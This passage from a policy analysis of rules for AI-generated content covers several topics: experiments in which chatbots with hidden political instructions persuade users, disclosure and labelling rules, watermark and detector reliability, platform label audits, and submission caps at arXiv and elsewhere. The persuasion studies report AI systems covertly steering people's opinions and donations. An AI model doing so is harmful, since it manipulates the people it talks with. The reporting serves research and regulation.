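The test covered only one issue and used relatively restrained instructions, and participants knew they were in a study. A company could change a model's training as well as its instructions, which might make the model more persuasive. A 1-point shift could decide a close election.

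### What persuasion experiments imply for disclosure

Everyone in the eight-week experiment knew they were using an AI, so a bot disclosure rule would have changed nothing in any of the three groups, including the one that moved 21 points. People in that group were also much more likely to say that the bot was trying to persuade them than people who had the unrelated chat. Recognising an attempt to persuade is therefore not enough to stop it from working, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that a clear warning beforehand can weaken it.

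A rule requiring companies to disclose the political instructions they give their chatbots would address hidden arguments, but those arguments had little persuasive effect in this experiment. The rule might still be worth having, since people have reason to object to secret manipulation even when it fails. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could look for such instructions by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions change over time. Users who received the hidden arguments were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it.

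Disclosure matters more when people do not know what they are talking to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a program. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems, ordinary people, champion debaters or professional canvassers. In the first experiment, AI moved opinions on British policy issues 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, had prepared for hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

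In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised them by under 7 pence. Nobody received a notice, so the study cannot show whether a notice would have reduced AI's advantage. A notice could have a larger effect here than in the study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, where almost everyone recognised the bot.

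Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. Its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

### A limit on length and speed

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a restriction that does not depend on disclosure. Their AI replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In one condition, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and steered its messages towards the debaters' average length.

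Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages cut its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, out of roughly 14, and left it as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the people and programs in the study, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded about equally. The limit may therefore work by reducing how much a listener has to take in.

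This is direct evidence for a content-neutral limit, with some reservations for a legislator. The researchers steered the average message length and did not impose a maximum, so a legal limit of 55 words would also cut off many human messages. The AI still moved people by about 10 points, and the restriction would not stop an operator from running thousands of slower conversations at once.

The restricted AI also seemed more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. A cap on length and speed could make a bot less persuasive but harder to recognise. A disclosure rule would compensate for the bot being harder to recognise, which is a reason to use both.

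### Pauses before sharing

Frischmann and Benesch proposed alerts that appear before someone shares a message. The main tests of this idea predate the spread of generative AI and concern human posts. Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false can help reduce the sharing of false news*, asked some of 501 people to explain why each headline was true or false before saying whether they would share it. They were less willing than the others to share false headlines and no less willing to share true ones. The experiment measured only intentions to share, and people who must explain every post may soon type anything to get past the question.

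Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, sent private messages to more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared links to unreliable news sites, asking them to judge the accuracy of one headline. The users then shared news from somewhat better sources, which is evidence that a reminder can improve what people actually share. It is little evidence about flooding, since a user can still post just as often.

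Twitter made a broader change before the 2020 American election, showing anyone who pressed the retweet button a box inviting them to add a comment. The company reported that retweets and quote tweets combined fell by 20%, and that many of the added comments were a single word. The change resembled a content-neutral limit, and it slowed accurate posts along with false ones. But Twitter had no control group, and sharing may have changed during the election for other reasons.

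In *The case against efficiency*, Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) use examples like these to argue that platforms should slow some interactions. They think this friction could reduce polarisation, disinformation and abuse without censorship. The paper is mainly an argument and a framework for classifying friction, and it proposes experiments to test how friction affects a whole platform.

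### Models of capped spread

*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2022) adapted a model of infectious disease and fitted it to 10.5 million tweets about false claims in the 2020 election. It then simulated measures such as removing posts, slowing viral ones and prompting users to share less. Single measures did little at realistic strength, but several modest ones together reduced the spread substantially. Because these reductions were simulated, they depend on the model's assumptions about how people pass messages on. A platform would also have to identify false claims before it could slow only those.

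Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2022), in *Learning through the grapevine*, studied limits that require no judgment about content. In their theoretical model, messages can change each time someone passes them on. They show that capping depth, the number of times a message can be relayed, can raise the share of true messages people receive. They also show that if a platform cannot cap depth, it helps to cap breadth, the number of people each user sends a message to.

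In a simplified example, a true yes-or-no message starts with one person and has a 10% chance of flipping each time somebody passes it on. It is right 90% of the time after one step, 82% after two and about 66% after five. If everybody sends it to 20 others for five steps, about 95% of the copies come from the last step, and only 67% of all copies are right. If everybody sends it to two others over the same five steps, about half the copies come from the last step, and 70% of all copies are right. Stopping the 20-person version after two steps raises the share of correct copies to 82%, because only short chains remain.

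The mechanism applies much less to a forwarded deepfake than to rumours that people retell in their own words, because every copy of the deepfake is exact and the video was false at the start. A cap would reduce how many people see the deepfake but would not raise the share of true copies. WhatsApp's forwarding limit restricts breadth, but the model alone cannot show how much that limit achieved.

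### Outcomes that can and cannot be compared

Label experiments mostly measure what one person believes a few minutes after seeing one item, while studies of friction measure how much people share or how far a message travels. A fall of 0.27 standard deviations in belief therefore can't be compared directly with a 20% fall in sharing. Halving the number of people who see a post might reduce harm about as much as halving how often people believe it, but none of these studies measured both belief and spread.

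Notices and limits can be compared only on persuasion, and only roughly. The plain AI label removed almost none of the persuasive effect, the notice that revealed the bot's instructions removed about 7 points of 13, and the limit on length and speed removed about 4 points of 14. These figures come from different models, issues and control groups, so they are not enough to conclude that revealing the instructions works better than limiting length and speed.

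Both kinds of rule also measurably burden lawful speech. Labels made people doubt true posts, and Twitter's prompt reduced sharing of everything. Researchers could compare these effects by testing a label and a prompt on the same feed and measuring both belief and sharing.

None of the experiments measured flooding. Most assigned individuals to different treatments, which works for testing labels because each person reads a label alone. A cap changes what other people see, so a proper test would have to assign whole communities or regions to different limits and compare their search results, replies and complaints.

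## Tests of detection and audits of platform labels

In the label experiments, the researchers knew which items AI had made because they had picked the items themselves. A platform or regulator has to find out by asking the person who posts an item, looking for a mark that the AI system left in the file, or running a detector that judges the content itself. Many people do not declare their use of AI, some files have lost their mark or never had one, and detectors miss some AI-made items and flag some human-made ones.

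### Declarations

Declarations are easy to collect, but the people whose posts most need a label have the least reason to add one. *Drowning in AI Slop* audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". It found 43 deepfakes in a sample of 400 posts, and only one had a caption that mentioned AI. It also cites a 2025 study of TikTok accounts run by AI agents, in which creators had labelled about 30% of the posts and TikTok had labelled 1%.

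Respectable publishers keep quiet too, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

### Signed metadata

Under the C2PA standard, a camera, editing program or image generator attaches a signed record to a file, stating the file's origin, its edits and whether AI was involved. Leica sold the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, and Adobe builds it into its editing software. Checking software can detect tampering with the record.

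A file's provenance record is much easier to lose than to forge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that taking a screenshot removes it, as does uploading the file to most platforms. A file without a record may be a genuine photograph from an old phone or a fake that has passed through a messaging app. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a platform could treat a missing record as suspicious only if genuine files carried records. Most do not, so this policy would cast suspicion on nearly everyone.

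A picture with a valid provenance record can still mislead, because a camera would sign a photograph of a staged robbery just as it would one of a real robbery. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that the standard's promoters have sometimes overstated what it does. The standard guarantees only that software can detect changes to the record and to certain parts of the file, and its designers did not intend it to establish authenticity.

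### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it survives more handling than metadata does. *Drowning in AI Slop* includes a small test of this. In September 2026 the researchers made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and found machine-readable signals in 15. They uploaded the files to the four platforms and downloaded them again where they could. Most of the signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools look for, which include Google's SynthID watermark.

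Text is harder to watermark because it has fewer places to hide a signal. In a simple scheme, the model slightly favours half of the vocabulary, chosen by a secret rule, and the detector counts the favoured words. Suppose human writing contains 50% favoured words on average and marked writing 60%. A 400-word article would then contain about 200 favoured words if a person wrote it and 240 if the model did, and fewer than one human article in 20,000 would reach 240 by chance. In a 50-word post, the averages would be 25 and 30, and about one human post in ten would reach 30. This is why the EU's Code of Practice exempts very short texts.

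Watermarks also depend on the company that makes the model, since there is nothing to find if it adds none.

### California's detection tools

In August 2026, soon after the California AI Transparency Act took effect, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked whether companies offered the detection tools the law requires. They chose 13 companies that appeared to have more than a million monthly users, including Google, Meta, Midjourney, ElevenLabs and TikTok. Seven had no dedicated public tool, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. In 243 tests, only one of the six available tools recognised every image made by its own company's system.

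That is a poor result for a duty that is easy to inspect. But Indicator published it on August 12, ten days after the duty began, and some of the seven companies may have been late to comply. The totals also don't show whether the tools failed because the companies had not marked the images or because the marks had not survived.

SB 1000, which took effect on September 30, replaces the "AI detection tool" with a "disclosure verification tool", according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A company must still let people check whether its system made a picture, video or recording, but it may now rely on another firm's tool. It may also limit access to prevent malicious use. The new name is more accurate, since a tool that looks for marks cannot detect AI content that has lost them.

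SB 1000 also removes the threshold of one million users, so the Act now covers an image generator with 900,000 users. It drops the duty to offer users a visible label, which leaves hidden marking as the main duty on companies that make AI systems. Under the new rule for licensees, a company that learns that a licensee has disabled the marking has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice, and a licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it.

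### Text detectors

Software that detects AI-written text without relying on a watermark used to be unreliable, but the best of it is now very accurate on long English texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, with general-purpose AI models on 36,427 documents. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 human-written English texts, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI.

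*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when there was little AI text to find, and the detector flagged two. A free, open detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or about 8%. One of the paper's researchers works at Pangram, but other work has found similar results. Given this gap between detectors, a law that told platforms to use "a detector" without setting a standard could produce almost no false positives or millions of them.

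A detector that flags none of 9,687 human texts could still have a false positive rate as high as about 0.03%. Desai and colleagues used documents averaging 751 words, far longer than most social media posts, and left non-English texts out of the count of false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 caught 71% of non-English AI texts and the open detector caught 36%.

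Text that a person wrote and AI then edited is harder to classify. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and its competitor GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts in a test on academic papers from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Those flags are correct if the rule covers any use of AI, but wrong if it exempts standard editing, as the EU's marking duty does.

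Detectors also disagree with one another. For the newspaper study, researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had classed as AI-made and 500 that it had classed as human-written. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles. In 108 of those cases, Pangram had classed the article as AI-made and GPTZero had not, even when its "mixed" verdicts were counted as AI. Whether an editor appears to have published unlabelled AI text could therefore depend on which detector is used.

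### Non-native writers and suspected bots

In 2023 Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Many detectors measure how predictable the words of a text are to a language model, because AI text tends to be predictable. People writing in a second language often use common words and regular sentences, so their writing looks predictable too. *Style as a Confound* (2026) examines this problem in 13 freely available detectors, ten of which rely on some form of word probability.

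Newer commercial detectors are probably much fairer, since they flag so few human texts of any kind. But a small group can have a higher error rate than the average. If 300 of the 9,687 texts were by non-native writers, for example, no false flags among them would still be consistent with a 1% error rate for that group.

Bot-detection tools classify accounts, and the evidence on them is older. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer, a tool many academics used, on 4,134 Twitter accounts known to be bots or people. Its scores were imprecise, especially for German accounts, and varied over time. Even with a cautious threshold, it misclassified some people as bots and some bots as people. Platforms have better information, such as login records, but outsiders cannot easily check how well they use it.

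A text detector cannot settle the matter, because people post AI-written text by hand and bots post sentences that people wrote.

Checking posts with a general-purpose model may also expose the people who wrote them. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could identify, from the text alone, the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. This adds to the unmasking problem that Lamo and Calo raised, since a platform could learn who an anonymous critic is while checking whether she is human.

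### The effect of the base rate

The reliability of a flag depends on both the detector and the share of posts made by AI. Suppose a platform checks 100 million posts with a detector that catches 95% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If AI made 10% of the posts, the detector flags 9.5 million of the 10 million AI posts and 900,000 of the 90 million human posts. The table repeats the calculation for two other shares of AI posts.

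| Share of posts made by AI | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Human posts as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38 million | 600,000 | about 1.6% |
| 10% | 9.5 million | 900,000 | about 9% |
| 1% | 950,000 | 990,000 | about 51% |

The same detector's labels are therefore fairly reliable where AI posts are common and much less so where they are rare. The number of people whose writing it mislabels as AI changes much less. On a forum for bereaved parents, where perhaps one post in 100 comes from AI, half of the "AI-generated" labels would be on posts by real parents.

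Estimates of the true share of AI-written text online vary. The Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 web pages collected in July 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). The figure was about 2% five years earlier, before ChatGPT existed, so some of the 10% is probably detector error. Pangram, which sells AI detectors, estimated that AI wrote more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn. LinkedIn disputes detection firms' results (Shibu, 2026, *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?*).

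A more accurate detector would wrongly flag fewer human posts. With a false-positive rate of 0.03%, the highest rate consistent with Pangram's perfect score, a platform with 90 million human posts would wrongly flag about 27,000 of them instead of 900,000. This assumes the detector is as accurate on short posts as on long documents, which is doubtful. At Pangram's list price of five cents per 100 words, checking 100 million posts of 100 words each would cost $5 million, although a large customer would surely negotiate a lower price. Desai and colleagues put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at less than a tenth of Pangram's.

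Detection errors are also spread unevenly across writers. A detector may repeatedly flag someone whose usual style resembles a chatbot's.

### How often platforms label AI posts

Several audits have tested whether platforms label AI posts made with well-known tools. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and published the results in March 2026 in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. *Drowning in AI Slop* followed in September with an upload test of 17 files. The table shows the share of AI items that each platform labelled in the two 2026 tests.

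| Platform | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

Platforms have probably improved, but the table exaggerates how much, especially for Instagram. The September files came from a single account and all showed a person walking down a street, and the two tests used different generators. Results also vary between tests. YouTube labelled every OpenAI item in March, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, but missed the one OpenAI video in the September test. Indicator found that even the upload device affected whether a label appeared.

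Platforms did worse on posts that people made for their own purposes, which are a harder test. Of the 43 deepfakes that the researchers found with search words such as "war", only 14 carried a platform's label. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 20% to 50%. The unlabelled ones may have come from tools that add no marks, or may have lost their marks on the way. Deepfakes in the study had a median of 160,000 views.

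Some labels are also easy to miss. About 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, which a viewer has to open.

All these audits measure missed labels, but none tested how many genuine photographs would be labeled by mistake when uploaded. *Drowning in AI Slop* reports five posts that carried an AI label although the researchers, after long inspection, saw no clear sign of AI. These may have been excellent fakes or genuine posts with wrong labels.

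### Platforms that label

YouTube requires creators to disclose photorealistic material that AI made or meaningfully altered, such as a fake tornado approaching a real city. According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, creators need not disclose beauty filters, colour adjustment, AI-written scripts or a clone of their own voice. If creators repeatedly fail to disclose, YouTube may remove their videos or end their share of advertising income.

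Since May 2026 YouTube has also added labels automatically when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* says that a label alone does not change how often the site recommends a video or whether it can earn money. A creator who disagrees with an automatic label can usually change the setting, which lets honest creators correct mistakes quickly but also makes it easy for dishonest ones to remove accurate labels.

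Creators cannot remove a label based on YouTube's own AI tools, a manual review or C2PA metadata. YouTube's May announcement makes labels permanent where the metadata show that AI made the whole item, but its help page mentions C2PA metadata in general. If YouTube follows the help page, a photographer who used an AI tool for a small repair might be unable to remove the label.

TikTok requires its users to label realistic AI content, and adds labels itself using detection models and C2PA data. In November 2025 TikTok (2025) announced a test of invisible watermarks and a setting that lets people see less AI content. TikTok is the only one of the four audited platforms that consistently writes its labels into downloaded files, so the information can carry over to other sites.

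Meta's rule for Instagram creators covers photorealistic video and realistic sound but not still images. Meta's systems add labels when they find signals from its own tools or standard industry marks. *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026) reports that since June 1, 2026, Meta has scanned advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and labelled AI material automatically, and that advertisers cannot opt out.

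### Platforms that demote

Snapchat and LinkedIn reduce the audience for AI posts, so their mistakes do more harm than a wrong label would. Since July 2026 Snapchat has not recommended wholly AI-generated videos on Spotlight, its feed of short videos. Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026) says that "No detection system is perfect" but mentions no way to appeal. Videos that people edit with Snapchat's own AI tools remain eligible, which favours the company's products.

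LinkedIn often shows what it considers AI slop only to the writer's direct contacts rather than deleting it, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*. Slop here means low-effort AI content with little original thought. LinkedIn also added a button for reporting suspected slop, which users clicked more than a million times in two weeks. The posts it classed as slop were soon getting 40% fewer views than a few weeks before.

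The Next Web reports that LinkedIn claims 94% accuracy for its detection but has published no false-positive figures. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of detection, because if 10% of posts are slop, a system that flags nothing is 90% accurate. A system with 94% accuracy misjudges 60,000 of every million posts, and nobody outside the company knows how many of those were human work.

LinkedIn's rule depends on quality as well as origin. A sales manager who writes platitudes without help could be put in the same category as a chatbot. A private company may make that judgment, but a law that ordered platforms to suppress generic posts would be content-based. People can also use the button against someone they dislike, as EFF feared they would use the reporting system in California's 2018 bill.

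Gupta reports that YouTube has gone beyond demotion and closed 16 channels, with a combined 35 million subscribers, under a policy against mass-produced videos.

### Reddit's labels for accounts

Reddit has no site-wide rule on AI content and leaves it to each forum's volunteer moderators. Its own rules cover accounts, and they come closer to a bot disclosure law than anything the other platforms do. Since March 31, 2026, Reddit has labeled the profiles of registered automated accounts "[App]", according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

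Reddit asks an unregistered account that behaves like a bot to prove that a person is behind it. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the check uses passkeys or Face ID, and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail it. The company says it does not need to know users' real names. Unlike a detector that labels people outright, the check lets a suspected user respond first. But a person without a suitable device may fail it, and a bot's operator may pass it on a phone and then let the software continue.

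### Appeals

Until recently, few platforms let users contest a wrong label. Gao et al. (2026) studied the policies of 40 platforms between April and June 2025 and found that only Pinterest and Vimeo offered an appeal for human work mislabelled as AI. At that time, users could not remove TikTok's automatic label. YouTube added a way to correct labels a year later.

An appeal does little good if the reviewer repeats the original mistake. According to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026), TikTok removed a video in 2026 in which a fact-checker from the British charity explained how to avoid false information about a war. TikTok cited its rule on violent and criminal behaviour and rejected the charity's appeal. The case did not involve an AI label, but a person appealing against one would face the same kind of review.

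### Liability for missed labels

So far platforms have chosen how strictly to label posts, and a law that punished them for missing AI posts would change that choice. Suppose a platform pays $100 for each AI post it fails to label and loses $1 to complaints for each human post it wrongly labels. It has 100 million posts, 10% of them made by AI. With the detector from the base-rate example, it misses 500,000 AI posts and pays $50 million, while its 900,000 wrong labels cost $900,000.

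The platform can set the detector to flag posts more readily. If the detector then catches 99% of AI posts but wrongly flags 5% of human ones, fines fall to $10 million and the cost of wrong labels rises to $4.5 million, a net saving of more than $36 million. The platform also wrongly labels another 3.6 million human posts, nine for each of the 400,000 additional AI posts it catches.

Detectors tend to mislabel more human writing as AI when users relax the settings. GPTZero's false-positive rate in a test on student essays rose about tenfold when researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI and accepted less confident verdicts, according to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026).

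Removing a post would protect the platform from such a fine more reliably than labelling it, and platforms already favour removal to some degree. Of the many moderation decisions about synthetic media that Instagram reported to the EU's public database between January 2025 and September 2026, 99.97% were removals or demotions. However, the database has no separate category for labels, so Instagram may also have labelled many posts that do not appear there.

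Current law mostly avoids creating this incentive. The Digital Services Act requires only reasonable, proportionate and effective measures from platforms, though EU regulators have given no guidance on how to treat mislabelled posts. Neither Article 50 nor California's 2027 duty to show origin data requires platforms to guess whether a post is synthetic. California's blocked law on election deepfakes did, and so would the proposals by Weaver and in *I Smell a Bot*.

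A legislature that wanted to hold platforms liable could penalize them only for ignoring an intact mark. A platform can check for a mark without guessing, so it would have little reason to label human posts as a precaution. YouTube draws nearly the same distinction by making labels based on metadata permanent and letting creators contest those based on its detector. However, platforms would face no penalty for fakes without a mark.

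## Volume caps in practice

Volume caps don't require detecting synthetic speech, but people can evade them with extra accounts, and the caps can block heavy users who have done nothing wrong. The evidence on both problems comes from institutions that have capped submissions, posts or forwarded messages. Most of these institutions are private, so the First Amendment does not restrict them.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

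arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. About 300 volunteer moderators check that new papers meet minimum standards, according to Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*. arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, or about 135 for each moderator in that last month. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the archive's announcement of its new limit.

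AI agents probably caused much of the latest growth. Contaldi (2026), a physicist who directed an AI agent to do the analysis, found that papers outside computer science increased by about 8% a year from 2022 to late 2025, close to the long-run rate, so ChatGPT had no visible effect on growth in those fields. From December 2025, after companies had released models that can work for long periods with little supervision, submissions were 17% above the trend. Mathematics papers with no computer science listing more than doubled in a year, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. The timing is consistent with agents causing the increase but does not prove that they did.

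Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers per calendar month, counted across all subjects. A 2024 limit of three active submissions at a time still applies. According to a summary of the rules posted by theHigherGeometer (2026), rejected papers count toward the monthly limit, and a paper counts only against the person who submits it, not the co-authors. Revised versions of a paper are limited separately to one a week after the fifth version. arXiv calls the monthly limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

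The limit applies whether or not the author used AI, which arXiv permits as long as authors disclose any significant use. arXiv's earlier measures were more selective. According to Gault (2026), it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025, began requiring new authors to get an established author's endorsement in January 2026, and in May announced one-year bans for submitting AI slop. CERN Courier reports that authors returning from suspension may be restricted to work that has already passed peer review, usually for their first three submissions.

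A ban punishes the person responsible, but only after a moderator has read the bad paper. Moderator time is scarce at arXiv, and a cap saves some of it without anyone having to judge a paper.

### Who reaches the limit

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, other authors' papers could wait days or weeks.

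Contaldi's figures for mathematics suggest that these authors do not account for most of the growth. Two-thirds of the increase came from more distinct authors, and the rest from authors writing more papers each with fewer co-authors. Dietterich may still be right, since a few people can waste a lot of moderators' time without writing most of the papers. But a per-person cap does little to limit growth that comes from an increase in the number of authors.

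Contaldi calculates that the limit could have affected at most 23.5% of September's mathematics papers. If arXiv had rejected them all, about 6,275 would have remained, still 59% more than a year earlier.

He saw no drop in submissions during the first three weeks of October. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that the full month set another record, with 42,152 papers. That was 4% more than in September, and both months had 22 weekdays. October is often busier than September, so the limit may have slowed the increase. The total also doesn't show whether people who had been submitting many weak papers sent fewer of them, which was the change the moderators most needed.

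### Prolific authors and paper mills

The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv restricts everyone for a problem it blames on a small group. She had the AI model Claude organise her complaints into a post, which she then revised. She expects the limit to hurt a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters, and anyone with a conference deadline. Because rejected papers count towards the limit, authors have a reason not to submit unusual papers that might be rejected.

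Avasthi also argues that the limit will miss its targets. arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and paper mills, which produce papers for sale, can rotate submitters in the same way. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this too. The limit therefore most restricts people who write alone and have nobody to submit for them. Contaldi found that single-author papers in mathematics rose by 70% within a year, so they account for much of the growth, whether the papers are good or bad.

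Avasthi would prefer that software check whether a paper's statistics match its data, and that journals give faster treatment to authors who attach their data, code and a record of what AI did. That would be a kind of provenance system, and it could help in experimental fields. It suits pure mathematics less well, because a proof has no instrument readings behind it.

The theoretical case for a quota is that authors know which of their own papers are best, so a quota can raise the average quality of submissions without anyone having to measure quality or detect AI. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) models an author with several papers whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the author may submit only two of ten papers and picks the best, their average value is about 0.86, compared with 0.5 if the author submits all ten.

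A fee that produced the same number of submissions could do slightly better, at 0.90, because an author with an unusually strong batch could pay to submit more of it. But this holds only if the fee deters all authors about equally. In the simplest version of this example, the quota does better once authors' sensitivity to the fee varies by more than about 15% of its average. A $100 fee is a far greater burden for a student in a poor country than for a well-funded laboratory.

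The model assumes that authors rank their own papers correctly. Lawford cites a study of a machine learning conference in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. The model also assumes that nobody can transfer a submission right, but arXiv's rule partly allows this through co-authors. A paper mill with no good papers cannot respond to a cap by selecting better ones.

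### Conferences, journals and grants

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited authors to five submissions for its 2027 meeting. Its programme committee explained that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. An author must also explain each one in a video, which checks for understanding, as a cap cannot.

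STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about double the 800 or so that recent meetings drew. The cap of five papers per person may have prevented a larger rise, but it was too loose to keep the total near 800, since 333 people submitting five papers each could have filled the whole list.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) estimates by simulation how strict a conference cap must be to matter. Existing caps saved little reviewing work. A much stricter rule, which let each lead author submit only the two papers they rated highest, cut submissions to 75.6% of all papers written and reviewing from 6 hours per paper written to 4.5. It also kept out about 6% of the best 3% of papers, because some prolific authors had a very good third paper.

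The cap of two did not disproportionately affect newcomers. The newest authors led 29% of the papers it blocked and 29% of all papers. Some conferences instead admit people based partly on a past acceptance, which does disadvantage newcomers.

Conferences and journals also have to decide whose allowance a joint paper counts against. The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will count all listed authors from January 2027 and allow each three submissions a year, according to Lawford. This prevents co-authors from taking turns as submitter, as they can under arXiv's rule, but a supervisor with four students may have to choose which of them can submit. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026) proposes a quota adjusted for co-authorship, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* adopted this type of rule in July 2026, after its submissions tripled in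 a year.

A cap can also be too weak on its own. *California Management Review* began charging a submission fee in September 2026 and said its existing caps had not been enough.

Since September 25, 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, has accepted no more than six applications per principal investigator per calendar year, including renewals and resubmissions. NIH set the cap after some investigators submitted very large numbers of applications, in one case more than 40 in a single round. It suspected that some had used AI. NIH also combined the cap with a provenance rule that bars applications substantially written by AI.

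NIH's cap is much easier to enforce than its rule on AI writing. Applicants use their real names and apply through a university, so a second identity is hard to get. A reviewer who suspects AI writing has to rely on a detector or a hunch. NIH has not shown how much the cap alone reduced its workload.

### Books, posts and forwarded messages

Commercial platforms have usually set their caps higher, because they earn money from volume. In September 2023 Amazon set an initial limit of three new titles a day per account on Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service. The company said it had not seen a spike in new titles but wanted to protect against abuse. It expected the limit to affect very few publishers, who could ask for an exception.

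A person using Amazon's full allowance can still publish more than 1,000 books a year. The limit probably stops only the crudest automation, and Amazon has not released figures showing its effect. Amazon also requires authors to tell the company about AI-generated text, but it does not share that information with readers.

For years, X, formerly Twitter, limited each account to 2,400 posts a day, or one every 36 seconds around the clock. The company said the limit was meant to reduce strain on its systems. It barely affected people, and it would not have affected the ballot measure campaign, whose 1,000 bots could have posted 2.4 million times a day within the limit.

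X's other restrictions had more effect. In 2023 the company ended most free automated access, and in July it temporarily limited how many posts a user could read each day. Elon Musk blamed data scraping and manipulation for the reading limit, which stopped ordinary users from seeing posts, including those by people who had never used a bot.

WhatsApp has published the most about the effects of its limits. In 2018, after mobs in India killed people whom rumours on the app had falsely accused of kidnapping children, it limited users there to forwarding a message to five chats at once. It extended the limit worldwide in 2019 and later reported that forwarding had fallen by 25% globally. In April 2020 it introduced its one-chat limit for messages already forwarded five or more times, and within weeks reported a 70% fall in such "highly forwarded" messages.

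The 70% figure probably overstates the drop in what people received. Someone who copies a rumour and pastes it into a new message resets the count, so the rumour keeps spreading without appearing in WhatsApp's figure. The limit also applies to each act of forwarding, not to a day's total, so a user can forward the same message again to other chats, and a single chat can be a group of about 1,000 people.

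Independent work by Philipe Melo and colleagues in 2019 supports a more modest conclusion. They combined data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia with a model of how diseases spread. They found that WhatsApp's five-chat forwarding limit could delay a message considerably but would not stop a very popular one from spreading through public groups. The delay gives fact-checkers time, but it helps less in the last hours before an election.

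### Limits on length

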